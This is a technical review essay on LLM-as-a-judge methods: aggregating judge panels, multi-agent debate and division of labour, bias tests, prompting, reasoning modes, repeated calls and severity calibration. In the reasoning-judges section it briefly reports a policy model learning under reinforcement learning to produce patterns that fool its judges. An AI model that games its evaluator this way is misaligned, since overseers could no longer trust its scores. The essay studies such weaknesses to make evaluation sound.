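Suppose judge A scores an answer q + 0.4ℓ and judge B scores it q − 0.1ℓ, where q is the answer's quality and ℓ is its length. The simple average is q + 0.15ℓ, which still rewards length. Giving A a weight of 0.2 and B a weight of 0.8 removes the effect of length, because 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0. But if both judges' scores were q + 0.4ℓ, any weights that added up to 1 would leave the same bonus for length.

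In practice, nobody knows these coefficients in advance. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, estimate the hidden influences on the scores without human labels. They begin with every judge's scores for many answers and calculate how closely each pair of judges moves together once the other judges are taken into account. They then split this pattern into two parts:

Θ = S − L

Θ is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the scores. S contains direct links between a few pairs of judges, such as two versions of one model. L contains a few hidden factors that affect many judges at once. The method treats the strongest factor as quality and uses it to estimate the quality of each answer. It treats the other factors as confounders, such as length or style. A second version, for yes/no verdicts and preferences, sorts the answers into hidden groups instead.

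The method's main weakness is its assumption that quality is the strongest factor the judges share. If every judge responded more to polish than to correctness, the method would label polish as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the choice of factor against a small set of human ratings when this seems likely. Their proof that the method can separate the factors also requires the factors to be nearly unrelated. But longer answers are often better, so the estimate of quality may include some of the preference for length.

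Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 12 datasets with 11 to 20 small judges. It came closest to the human ratings on all six datasets with numerical scores. The largest reduction in error was 26.8%, on UltraFeedback, but that is relative to a majority vote, which suits numerical scores poorly. The reduction there was about 9% relative to a plain average.

One of the two versions was the most accurate method on five of the six classification and preference datasets, but which version was best varied by dataset. On SHP, a dataset of human preferences, the second version was right 69.5% of the time, a plain average 63.4%, and the first version 54.3%. An evaluator who picks the wrong version can therefore do worse than with no correction.

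Some evidence suggests that the method finds real confounders. On a set of peer reviews, one hidden factor correlated at 0.49 with review length. Zhao and colleagues also used answers to which other researchers had added fake citations. The citations changed the combined score by an average of 0.23 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.33 for a plain average of the judges' scores.

Kohli is more pessimistic about weighting the judges' votes. Giving accurate judges more weight, or estimating each judge's error rates from how the judges agree with one another, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and a panel of independent judges. A method that weighted judges by the correlations between their errors closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple vote on AlphaNLI. Kohli expects methods like CARE to face the same limit but did not test them. The two sets of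 results may differ because Kohli's judges were stronger models that gave one-word labels, which contain less information than numerical scores.

A simpler precaution is to take the median of the judges' scores instead of the average, which limits the effect of a single faulty judge. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky) shows that one corrupted judge can bias a plain average without limit. A fixed scale limits the bias, but it can still be large. If four judges score an answer 6, 6, 7 and 7 and a fifth refuses the task and returns 1, the average drops from 6.5 to 5.4, while the median drops only to 6. The median doesn't protect against a mistake that most of the judges make.

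### Disagreement as a warning

With a panel, an evaluator can also see where judges disagree, which isn't possible with a single judge. On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. An evaluator could accept the unanimous verdicts and have a person review the rest.

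That rule would catch about 251 of the panel's 280 errors, or 90%, but a person would have to review 68% of the items. Reviewing the same number at random would catch 68% of the errors, so disagreement helps to choose which items to review. With judges that disagree less often, a person would have fewer items to review, but more of the judges' errors might be unanimous.

Unanimity is also much weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli calculates that if the nine judges had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02% of the unanimous items instead of 9.1%. A single judge's confidence doesn't solve this problem either. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the language-model judges were most likely to repeat Jev's errors when Jev was most confident. To estimate how many errors remain, an evaluator therefore needs people to check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts as well as the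 disputed ones.

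## Judges that discuss their verdicts or divide the work

The judges in a panel never see one another's verdicts. In other systems the judges work together, and developers usually call them agents. Each agent is a language model with a role written into its prompt, and several agents often run on the same model. You et al. sort these systems into two designs. In one, the agents discuss an answer before a final verdict. In the other, each agent handles one criterion or one type of error, and a further step merges the results.

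### How a discussion works

*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is an early discussion system. Each agent receives the question, two answers and a role, such as critic or member of the general public. The first agent comments on the answers, and the second reads that comment before adding its own. By default, there are two agents, and each comments twice. The system then takes a majority vote of their verdicts, or averages their scores if the task calls for scores.

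In one example, three agents compared two similar lists of tips for coping with stress. The first preferred the more detailed list, the second raised the question of whether detail or brevity was more helpful, and the third rated the lists equal. The final verdict was a tie, which matched the human annotators' verdict. The discussion kept the first agent's preference for detail from deciding the outcome, as it might have with a single judge.

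On 80 open-ended questions, discussion raised agreement with people from 53.8% to 60.0% for GPT-3.5 and from 61.3% to 63.8% for GPT-4. These gains amount to five questions for GPT-3.5 and two for GPT-4, and chance alone typically moves accuracy on 80 questions by about five percentage points. More rounds of discussion did not help.

The gain for GPT-3.5 disappeared when both agents had the same role, so Chan and colleagues conclude that different roles are essential. But they set the temperature to zero, so two agents with the same role had little to disagree about. A better control would be four independent calls with some randomness, since the discussion used four responses. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) likewise criticizes several early debate studies, including ChatEval, for not controlling for equal computing budgets.

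### How dividing the work works

HiMATE is the system that You and colleagues cite for their claim that single judges suffer cognitive overload. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *HiMATE*, designed it to grade translations. It follows a classification of errors that human graders use, with 5 broad categories, such as accuracy, and 19 specific types, such as omission. Grading has four steps:

1. Each of 19 agents looks for one type of error and rates anything it finds as major or minor.
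2. An agent that found an error corrects the translation and compares the two versions. If the correction improves nothing, the error was probably not real.
3. If the agent's confidence is still low, it discusses the error with an agent responsible for the broader category. Each speaks at most twice.
4. The system subtracts points for every remaining error, with more for major errors than for minor ones.

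Zhang and colleagues did compare joint and divided grading on the same model. Their single agent looks for all the error types in one prompt. These are the results for 1,875 translations from Chinese to English, where a higher correlation with human scores and a lower average error are better:

| Method | GPT-4o-mini, rank correlation | GPT-4o-mini, average error | Qwen2.5 72B, rank correlation | Qwen2.5 72B, average error |
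|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.345 | 0.043 | 0.341 | 0.036 |
| One agent per error type | 0.359 | 0.161 | 0.397 | 0.057 |
| With self-checking | 0.370 | 0.118 | 0.406 | 0.048 |
| With self-checking and discussion | 0.404 | 0.042 | 0.413 | 0.028 |
| GEMBA-MQM, an earlier single-agent prompt | 0.381 | 0.076 | 0.407 | 0.042 |

Division alone raised the correlation for all three models in both language pairs. But it also made the scores less accurate in all six cases, with an average error 1.6 to 4.2 times the single agent's.

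The agents reported too many errors. For one short Chinese sentence, they reported five, while human annotators had marked one. An agent that looks only for omissions cannot tell that another agent has already reported the same problem as a mistranslation. False alarms also accumulate: if each of 19 agents wrongly reported an error in 5% of translations, there would be about one false error per translation on average. Self-checking and discussion removed many of the extra errors, and the full system's average error was lower than the single agent's in three of the six cases.

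HiMATE used far more computation than the baseline, because its first step alone takes 19 agents and the baseline uses one. On Chinese to English, GEMBA-MQM (last row of the table) had a higher correlation than division alone for all three models, so a different single prompt helped more than 19 specialised ones. On English to German, division alone was slightly ahead of GEMBA-MQM for two models and level with it for the third.

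HiMATE therefore only weakly supports the overload claim. Zhang and colleagues argue that agents do better on narrow tasks, but they used the same error types throughout, and detecting a capacity limit would require comparing error lists of different lengths.

### Isolating the effect of division

Many systems divide the work but also use debate, worked examples or special scoring rules, so a good overall result is weak evidence that the division helped. Feng, Su and colleagues (2024), in *M-MAD*, tried to separate these effects. They divided translation grading into accuracy, fluency, style and terminology, had two agents debate each dimension, and had a final judge merge the results. Their main score averages four measures of agreement with human graders. Removing the division lowered it from 0.808 to 0.767, while removing the debate lowered it only to 0.802.

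The first of those drops overstates the value of dividing the work, because the undivided version still included a debate, and debate worked badly on undivided grades. When Feng and colleagues applied three existing debate methods to GEMBA-MQM's results, its score fell from 0.784 to between 0.665 and 0.728. A fairer comparison leaves debate out of both systems. The divided system then scores 0.802 and GEMBA-MQM 0.784, a gain of 0.018 instead of 0.041, and some of that gain may come from the final judge.

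Keramati, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MADRAG*, ran a cleaner test on student essays. They compared one judge that scored every quality of an essay with a set of judges that each scored one quality. They also tested both arrangements with example essays that people had already scored, and added a debate between an advocate and a sceptic. The table covers 2,474 cases in which a human rater gave the highest or lowest possible score, and shows how often the system came within one point of it:

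| Arrangement | Without scored examples | With scored examples |
|---|---|---|
| One judge for all qualities | 47.7% | 56.6% |
| One judge per quality | 42.4% | 75.3% |
| One judge per quality, after a debate | 57.5% | 79.5% |

Dividing the work made the scores worse without examples but added almost 19 points with them. One explanation is that a judge scoring a single quality needs to know what a high or low score looks like, and can use the examples better when it has nothing else to compare. On a second set of essays, division helped even without examples, but that result comes from only 67 cases. The paper's text reports the drop without examples for this second set, which contradicts its table.

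Idowu and Almasoud (2026), in *Specialists or Generalists?*, had GPT-5.1 grade 450 essays from 1 to 6, both as a single grader and as a group of agents. In the group, three specialists scored content, structure and language, and a "chairman" set the final grade. Agreement with human grades was 0.745 for the group and 0.717 for the single grader, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily. The group used four calls per essay instead of one.

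Almost all of the advantage came from weak essays. Of the 30 essays that people had given the lowest grade, the group identified 22 and the single grader 14. On essays with a grade of 4, the single grader was right more often (61% against 57%). Idowu and Almasoud attribute the gain to a rule in the chairman's prompt that the final grade must be the lowest if any specialist gives the lowest score. The single grader had the official rubric but not this rule, which it could also have applied by scoring the three areas before choosing a grade. The experiment therefore can't show that separate specialists were necessary.

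*LLM Agents at the Roundtable* (2025) used four agents to grade essays. Agreement with people rose by 22.9% when each agent assessed three qualities instead of one, and by a further 2.5% with five. If narrow tasks were the main benefit, the added qualities should have lowered agreement. But they also gave the system more information about each essay, which could easily outweigh some interference between the qualities.

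### What debate does to a judge's biases

Discussion is one proposed remedy for the biases of a single model (You and colleagues). Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Judging with Many Minds*, using two frameworks. In the first, a debate, a judge scores two answers, a critic whose prompt encourages disagreement challenges the verdict, and the judge keeps or revises its scores. This repeats for three rounds, and the judge makes the final decision. In the second, several models judge the answers independently, and a "meta-judge" reads their verdicts and either selects the best one or writes its own.

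They measured four biases by changing the prompt and checking whether the verdict stayed the same:

consistency = (pairs with the same verdict before and after the change) / (all pairs)

They tested for position bias by swapping the order of the answers, and for verbosity bias by lengthening one answer while trying to keep its quality about the same. To test for bandwagon bias, they added a statement that most people preferred one of the answers. To test for what they call chain-of-thought bias, they asked the agents to reason through the task first.

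Consistency fell sharply after the first round of debate for all four, and later rounds barely restored it. These are the figures for verbosity on 480 pairs from MT-Bench, with the same model as judge and critic:

| Model | Before debate | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 0.736 | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.716 | 0.637 | 0.598 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.720 | 0.665 | 0.656 |
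| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.746 | 0.687 | 0.704 |

Across all judge-critic pairings, and with a second dataset included, the first round lowered consistency on the verbosity test by about 0.08, while the meta-judge lowered it by only about 0.01 compared with a single judge. When the meta-judge wrote its own verdict instead of selecting one, the drop was too small to distinguish from zero.

Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but their measure can't quite establish this because it counts every changed verdict, including changes towards the shorter answer and changes that would have happened anyway. A critic whose instructions favour disagreement may make verdicts less stable without making them more biased. The largest fall, about 0.11, was on the chain-of-thought test, which leaves the answers as they are and adds no cue in favour of either. That looks more like general instability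 than a growing preference for length. Running each debate twice with an unchanged prompt would show how much of the fall is noise. Rao and Callison-Burch did a similar check by repeating their joint calls.

Even on this reading, debate did not correct a preference for length as its supporters had hoped. Lengthening an answer changed more verdicts with debate than without it.

Ma and colleagues also added an agent that was debiased only against position bias. It uses PINE, a method that changes how a model processes its input so that the order of the answers has no effect. With the PINE agent as critic, GPT-4o-mini's consistency on the position test reached 0.831 on MT-Bench after three rounds, compared with 0.648 when it debated itself and 0.793 without debate. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.821 with the PINE critic, 0.727 when it debated itself and 0.814 without debate. On the second dataset, Llama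 was less consistent with the PINE critic (0.788) than alone (0.823).

The debiased critic therefore repaired most of the damage from debate but improved little on a single judge. It had almost no effect on the meta-judge, which selected PINE's verdict less often than it would have by chance. PINE ran on an older model, so its explanations may have been less convincing than the other models'. There is also no result for a critic without verbosity bias. Such a critic would be harder to build, because no change to the way a model reads text makes it ignore only length.

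### How conformity spreads errors

Discussion can make the judges' errors less independent, because each judge reads what the others have written. In the earlier voting example, three independent judges were each right 70% of the time, and their majority was right 78.4% of the time. Suppose instead that the second and third judges see the first verdict and copy it half the time, and otherwise decide for themselves.

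When the first judge is right, a follower is wrong only if it doesn't copy and then makes its own mistake, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. When the first judge is wrong, a follower is right with a probability of 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The majority is right with a probability of

0.7 × (1 − 0.15²) + 0.3 × 0.35² ≈ 0.721

Three quarters of the benefit of voting is lost. When the judges are unanimous, they are now wrong 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they were independent. Yet they look more trustworthy, because they are unanimous in 63% of cases instead of 37%.

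Discussion can still help if good arguments persuade more often than bad ones. Suppose the followers copy a correct verdict 60% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The majority is then right 78.4% of the time, the same as without discussion. In this example, correct verdicts must be three times as persuasive as wrong ones for discussion not to reduce accuracy. That may happen in mathematics, where one agent can point to a faulty step. It seems less likely when the agents weigh detail against brevity and share a preference for detail.

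Wrong verdicts appear to be quite persuasive. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) reviews research finding that language models, especially small ones, tend to conform to answers they are shown, and that agents sometimes give up a correct answer to join a wrong consensus. Keramati and colleagues examined their system's mistakes on essays where the human raters broadly agreed. The main cause was the judge adopting the debaters' framing in 33% of these mistakes and accepting a baseless claim from the debate in another 18%.

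Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, had three small judges mark answers as correct or incorrect, then criticise one another and revise their verdicts for up to five rounds. This debate lowered accuracy in every configuration. A majority vote without discussion raised accuracy, but by only 0.06 percentage points.

This also helps explain why the meta-judge held up better than the debate. Its judges reach their verdicts separately, so an early mistake cannot spread from one to the next, although the meta-judge may still choose a wrong verdict that is persuasive.

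### What a fair comparison needs

To show that discussion or division improves on a single judge, an experiment has to hold three things equal:

- **The base model.** Otherwise a better model could account for the gain. If the agents run on different models, the right comparison is an independent vote among those same models.
- **The rubric.** The single judge needs every criterion, scoring rule and worked example that the agents have. Idowu and Almasoud's single grader lacked the rule that seems to have made the difference.
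- **The amount of computing.** Tokens or cost are better measures than calls, because the length of a call varies so much. A single judge can use the same budget to give several independent verdicts, which the evaluator then averages or puts to a vote.

For HiMATE, that would mean running the single-agent prompt about 19 times with some randomness, averaging the scores, and comparing the average with the 19 specialists' result before any self-checking or discussion. If the specialists still did better, the improvement would be due to dividing the work.

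When a system with more agents also uses more tokens, the comparison favours it, so the result can still be informative if that system loses. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a phone. One of them, WebJudge, divides the work into stages. It lists the key requirements, rates each screenshot for relevance, and then judges the outcome. With GPT-5-mini as the model, WebJudge was right 87.6% of the time, while a simple judge was right 90.8% of the time and used a twentieth of the tokens.

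Most equal-budget tests involve solving problems rather than judging answers. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three agents debating for three rounds beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three sets of questions, but had no advantage over a majority vote of nine independent answers from the same model. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports the result in its title for equal reasoning budgets. Pavlíček and colleagues cite one study in which debate did better at equal compute, but by only 1.3 points, within the study's margin of error.

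Pavlíček and colleagues' own experiment is closer to judging. For each of 300 real-world claims, their systems had to decide whether fixed evidence supported it, refuted it, left it undecided, or was conflicting. In the "Tribunal", two agents proposed quotations for and against a claim, a program checked that the quotations were real, and an auditor assessed what each one proved. The auditor could not see which side had proposed a quotation or what it was meant to show. This protected the auditor from some of the pressure to conform. A program then derived the verdict or abstained.

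A single call to a 9-billion-parameter model gave the right verdict on 186 claims, and a majority vote of five calls to the same model was right on 196. Using the Tribunal's decision where it reached one, and the single judge's verdict elsewhere, gave 195 correct verdicts at a cost similar to the vote's. The Tribunal alone was right on only 153 to 164, because it abstained on almost half the claims. Using a larger model, or one from a different family, as the auditor did not make the Tribunal's decisions more accurate or more independent of the single judge's.

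## Improving a single judge instead

Some of the gains from dividing the work came from methods that a single judge could also have used, such as Idowu and Almasoud's rule about the lowest score. A developer with one judge can change its prompt, let it reason before it answers, call it several times, train it, or adjust its scores to match people's. These remedies correct different errors, and a change that brings a judge closer to people overall can leave its bias toward longer answers unchanged or even strengthen it.

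### Better prompts

Soumik tried several prompts on the five judges from the padding test, using 400 MT-Bench pairs that people had labelled as a win for one answer or a tie. The baseline prompt asked only for a verdict with reasons. The order swap recorded a tie if the two verdicts conflicted. The rubric had five criteria, and the step-by-step prompt required an analysis before the verdict. The combined version put the rubric and the analysis in one prompt and ran it in both orders. These are the rates of agreement with people:

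| Judge | Baseline | Order swap | Rubric | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The combined version raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. Flash had the highest agreement and cost about $0.001 per comparison, against $0.015 for Claude. Its 1.5-point lead is well within the margin of error, so a cheap judge with a good prompt matched the expensive ones but did not clearly beat them.

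With 20 comparisons against the baseline, about one would look significant by chance. Soumik therefore applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction, in which the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. The abstract reports three gains that remain significant after the correction, while the discussion reports two. The difference seems to come from the choice of statistical test. Claude's gain from step-by-step analysis has a p-value of 0.0009 in a regression, which is below the third threshold of about 0.0028, but 0.004 in a simpler paired test, which is above it. The combined gains for Claude and Flash remain significant after correction in both tests, and Llama's gain of 4.5 points is not significant after correction in either.

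Some of the improvement comes from calling more ties. People called a tie on 24% of these pairs, while Flash did so on 4% with the baseline prompt and 16% with the combined one. On LLMBar, one answer is always better, so a tie is always wrong, and the order swap lowered agreement for all five judges, by between 1.5 and 11.1 points. The swap identifies unstable verdicts but doesn't make the judge better at picking the right answer. For example, if a judge's verdict depends on the order in 20% of pairs, a single call gets about half of those right by chance, while the swap turns them all into ties and lowers agreement by ten points.

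Step-by-step analysis did not have this drawback. On LLMBar, it raised Claude's agreement from 74.0% to 87.0%, raised three other judges' agreement by less, and did not change Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

But the judges' average bias towards length grew even as they agreed more closely with people. The average padding score of the five judges rose from +0.18 with the baseline prompt to +0.33 with the combined one. It went up for every judge except Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4o, which had been neutral, moved from −0.04 to +0.28. Step-by-step analysis alone raised the average to +0.30, so the rubric may not be the main cause, even though completeness is one of its criteria. Perhaps a judge that examines each answer in detail finds more to praise in the longer one. The combined prompt also barely changed Claude's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for markdown.

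A much smaller change is to add one sentence to the judge's prompt about what matters for the type of question. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested this on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2. The judge scores each question's four answers separately from 1 to 10, and is right only if the correct answer scores higher than the other three. The extra sentence raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 74.7%.

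The gain was largest in mathematics, where the sentence told the judge to check the logic, the steps and the final answer. GPT-5.4 improved from 61.2% to 73.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 75.3% to 68.1%. When Lail and Markham averaged eight calls, Claude's drop was larger, from 89.0% to 75.3%. Even an instruction that looks helpful can make a particular judge perform worse, so a developer has to test it on that judge.

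### Reasoning before the verdict

Many newer models can write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers can usually switch this on or off. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared the two modes in three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, showing every pair in both orders. They also tried other ways to improve the judge without reasoning. For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, accuracy was as follows:

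| Method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 1 |
| Three calls combined | 96.1% | 61.7% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 3 |
| Seven worked examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 1.3 |
| Reasoning switched on | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 1.8 |

Reasoning gained 10.5 points on average with less than twice the compute, while combining three calls gained less than one point with three times the compute. The rubric did better than reasoning on safety, probably because the right verdict there depends on a policy, such as when a refusal is appropriate, that the rubric states and a judge can't work out by reasoning alone.

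To test for verbosity bias, Jayarao and colleagues had another model lengthen the wrong answer and checked how often the judge's verdict held. Consistency rose from 73.86% without reasoning to 83.48% with it. On hard chat questions, it rose from 59.45% to 71.89%, so the reasoning judge still failed on more than a quarter of them.

The improvement may have little to do with length. An irrelevant sentence about volunteering at an animal shelter also changed verdicts, and reasoning raised consistency on that test by 8.6 points in the same two categories, compared with 9.6 for padding. Consistency in those categories rose by 13.6 points on the test for position bias, so reasoning seems to have made the judge more consistent in general.

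The benefit of reasoning also depends on the task and the size of the judge. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, tested Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. The gains were largest in mathematics and coding, where a judge can check each step, and small or negative for safety and factual knowledge. In some of the failures, the judge's reasoning included irrelevant considerations. Larger judges had less to gain because they were already more accurate without reasoning.

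They therefore trained a router, a model that decides for each pair whether the judge should reason. In simple terms, it solves

maximise P(verdict is correct) subject to average tokens per verdict ≤ C

where C is the budget. A router can fail if the questions it meets in use differ from those in training. To prevent this, the training gives extra weight to examples on which the router is often wrong and to those that cost most. The resulting router gave better accuracy for its cost than other routing methods when the questions changed.

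There is less evidence for large models. Neither study tested a judge above 8 billion parameters, and Lail and Markham switched reasoning off in GPT-5.4 and the Claude models to isolate the effects of their prompts. Soumik used larger judges but asked them for step-by-step analysis, which is not the same as using a reasoning mode. The most relevant result comes from the reinforcement learning experiments in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). Training with reasoning judges produced better models than training with non-reasoning judges, but with enough training a small Llama model still learned patterns that fooled GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120b.

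### Repeating the call

Lail and Markham found that scoring each answer eight times and averaging the scores, instead of scoring it once, raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 71.7% to 81.5%. That seems to conflict with the gain of about two points that Yang and colleagues found with five votes from a small Qwen3 judge.

Ties could explain most of the difference. A single whole number from 1 to 10 often gives two answers the same score, and the benchmark counts a tie as an error. Averaging eight scores cut ties from 20.4% of questions to 4.5%. Suppose that every tie was between the correct answer and one other. Breaking the ties with a coin toss would then have given

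one call: 71.7 + 20.4/2 = 81.9%

eight calls: 81.5 + 4.5/2 ≈ 83.8%

The benefit of eight calls would shrink from 9.8 points to 1.9. Some of the real ties were probably between wrong answers, so the true benefit should be higher. Still, much of the gain may come from a finer scale. A developer could try to get the same effect from one call by asking the judge for a score out of 100 or for a direct comparison of the tied answers.

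Smaller models gained more (14.4 points for GPT-5.4 mini and 19.1 for GPT-5.4 nano). About 70% of the benefit came from the first three calls. The most accurate judge in the study was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with eight calls and the extra sentence about the question type. It reached 85.8% accuracy at an estimated 1.3 times the cost of calling GPT-5.4 once. Adding a previously scored example to the prompt helped slightly with one call, but not with eight.

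Sunkavalli's study of essay grading shows that asking one judge to score repeatedly helps little when the scale is already fine-grained. Each of the 12 judges scored the Portuguese essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Consistent differences in harshness between judges made up 16.7% of the variance in scores, and disagreements between judges over individual essays made up another 14.3%. Averaging one judge's calls can reduce only the variation between repeated calls, which made up 7.8%.

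Nine of the twelve judges met a common standard for reproducible scores with a single call, and the other three needed two. The judges' scores were much less accurate than they were stable. On three of four sets of English essays, each marked by two trained raters, even the best judge's error was at least as large as the typical gap between the raters.

### Training away interference

Separate calls remove the influence of neighbouring criteria, but they cost more than a joint call. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* describes a training method called SARA (Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment), which aims to give a joint call the same independence. It uses the judge's own behaviour with one criterion at a time as the target, so it needs no human labels. Each training step works like this:

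1. The judge grades an answer on all the criteria in one call, writing an analysis and a verdict for each.
2. A program splits the output into separate analyses.
3. A "teacher", which is a slowly updated copy of the judge, reads each analysis with only the relevant criterion in its prompt. It calculates how likely each word of the analysis would be in that setting.
4. Training moves the judge's probabilities, which it calculates with the full list in its prompt, towards the teacher's.

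The quantity that training minimises is

loss = D(analyses) + 0.4 × D(verdicts and formatting)

where D measures how far the judge's probabilities are from the teacher's. For the analyses, the teacher sees one criterion. For the verdicts and formatting, it sees the whole list, which keeps the output in the required layout. Without the second term, the model lost that layout within tens of training steps. SARA therefore doesn't copy the separate verdicts directly. It changes the analysis, and the verdict follows from that. The researchers also shuffle the criteria and add irrelevant ones during training, so that the judge learns to ignore both.

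The share of answers on which every joint verdict matched the separate one changed as follows:

| Judge | ResearchQA, before | ResearchQA, after | HealthBench, before | HealthBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22% | 59% | 22% | 34% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 52% | 34% | 38% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25% | 42% | 36% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 34% | 8% | 18% |

Training on ResearchQA alone also made Qwen3-14B more consistent on FLASK, where its joint and separate verdicts matched 82.0% of the time, up from 72.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning on separate verdicts joined into one text is simpler and did just as well on ResearchQA, with 54% full matches for Qwen3-14B. SARA had the advantage of changing the judge's verdicts less in other respects.

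A judge can become more consistent without becoming more correct, as the researchers point out. On HealthBench, training made Qwen3-8B's joint verdicts agree with GPT-4.1 less often, perhaps because it pulled them towards the model's separate verdicts, which had agreed with GPT-4.1 less to begin with. The other three judges' joint agreement with GPT-4.1 rose by 0.4 to 2.9 points. The test set had 50 conversations, so both the drop and the gains are uncertain.

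SARA is limited by the quality of the separate verdicts it learns from, so it won't correct a judge that favours padded answers even when it sees one criterion at a time. It also requires access to the model's weights, which rules out most commercial judges. The trained judges wrote 50% to 70% more on HealthBench, which reduces the savings from a joint call. SARA worked less well when Qwen3-14B used its reasoning mode, with full matches on ResearchQA rising only from 22% to 29%, because the model's reasoning often mixed several criteria in one paragraph and was hard to split.

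### Calibrating a harsh or lenient judge

Sunkavalli's main finding concerns severity, a judge's general tendency to score lower or higher than people do. The 12 judges all had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. Four of them show the pattern:

| Judge | Average difference from human scores | Correlation with human scores |
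|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

Correlation doesn't detect this because subtracting 150 points from every score leaves it unchanged. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation of all 12 judges, so a developer who chose a judge by correlation would get one that marks essays 147 points too low. The human scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, so they may be too high or too low overall, but that wouldn't affect the spread between judges. On the English essays, the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two trained raters differed by about 1%.

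A judge's severity does not bias a comparison between two models, because it shifts both scores by the same amount. It matters when a score is compared with a fixed standard, such as a pass mark or a safety threshold.

The simplest correction uses a sample of "anchor" essays that people have also scored:

corrected score = judge's score − average of (judge's score − human score) on the anchors

Without calibration, the judges' typical (root-mean-square) error on new essays was 191 points. Calibration cut it to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Stretching or compressing the scale as well brought it to 154, but a more flexible method that matched the whole distribution of scores overfitted and left it at 178. The drop from 191 to 160 removes only about 30% of the squared error. Most of the rest is disagreement over particular essays, which adjusting the average can't fix.

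With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite, a harsh judge, failed 56% of all essays even though their human scores were passes. With 100 anchors, that share fell to 10%, but the share it wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays were still misclassified.

A single offset may also be wrong for part of the scale. The judges were harsher on better essays in two of the four English essay sets, showed no such pattern in the third, and were harsher on worse essays in the fourth. Severity also changed with the rubric, even for the same essays, so a developer needs new anchors for each task and prompt. An offset doesn't reduce verbosity bias either, because it shifts the scores of long and short essays by the same amount. Reducing that bias requires a correction that includes length, such as the regression used for AlpacaEval.

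### When the judge model changes

A calibration works only for the judge it was made for. Suppose a school uses Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scores 56 points too low on average, and corrects for this by adding 56 to every score. It then switches to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scores 189 points too low on average, but keeps the old correction. The average grade falls by 133 points, and the students appear to have become much worse writers even though their essays haven't changed.

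The other version changes Sunkavalli measured moved scores in both directions. Scores rose by 45 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and by 125 from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. They fell by 19 from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 and by 71 from Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick. A developer cannot predict the next shift from the last one, even within a model family. All the judges ran on one company's servers, so some of each shift could come from the software that runs the model.

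A newer or larger model is not necessarily a more accurate judge. Yang and colleagues compared successive releases of MiniMax's models on four datasets and found no significant improvement in any of nine tests. Going from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to the 32-billion one raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 67.8%, but on PandaLM, a set of more ordinary comparisons, accuracy fell from 77.9% to 76.9%. Padding did affect stronger judges less, with a measured verbosity bias on LLMBar of 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. But the padding was the same stock text each time, which is easier to recognise than a wordy answer.

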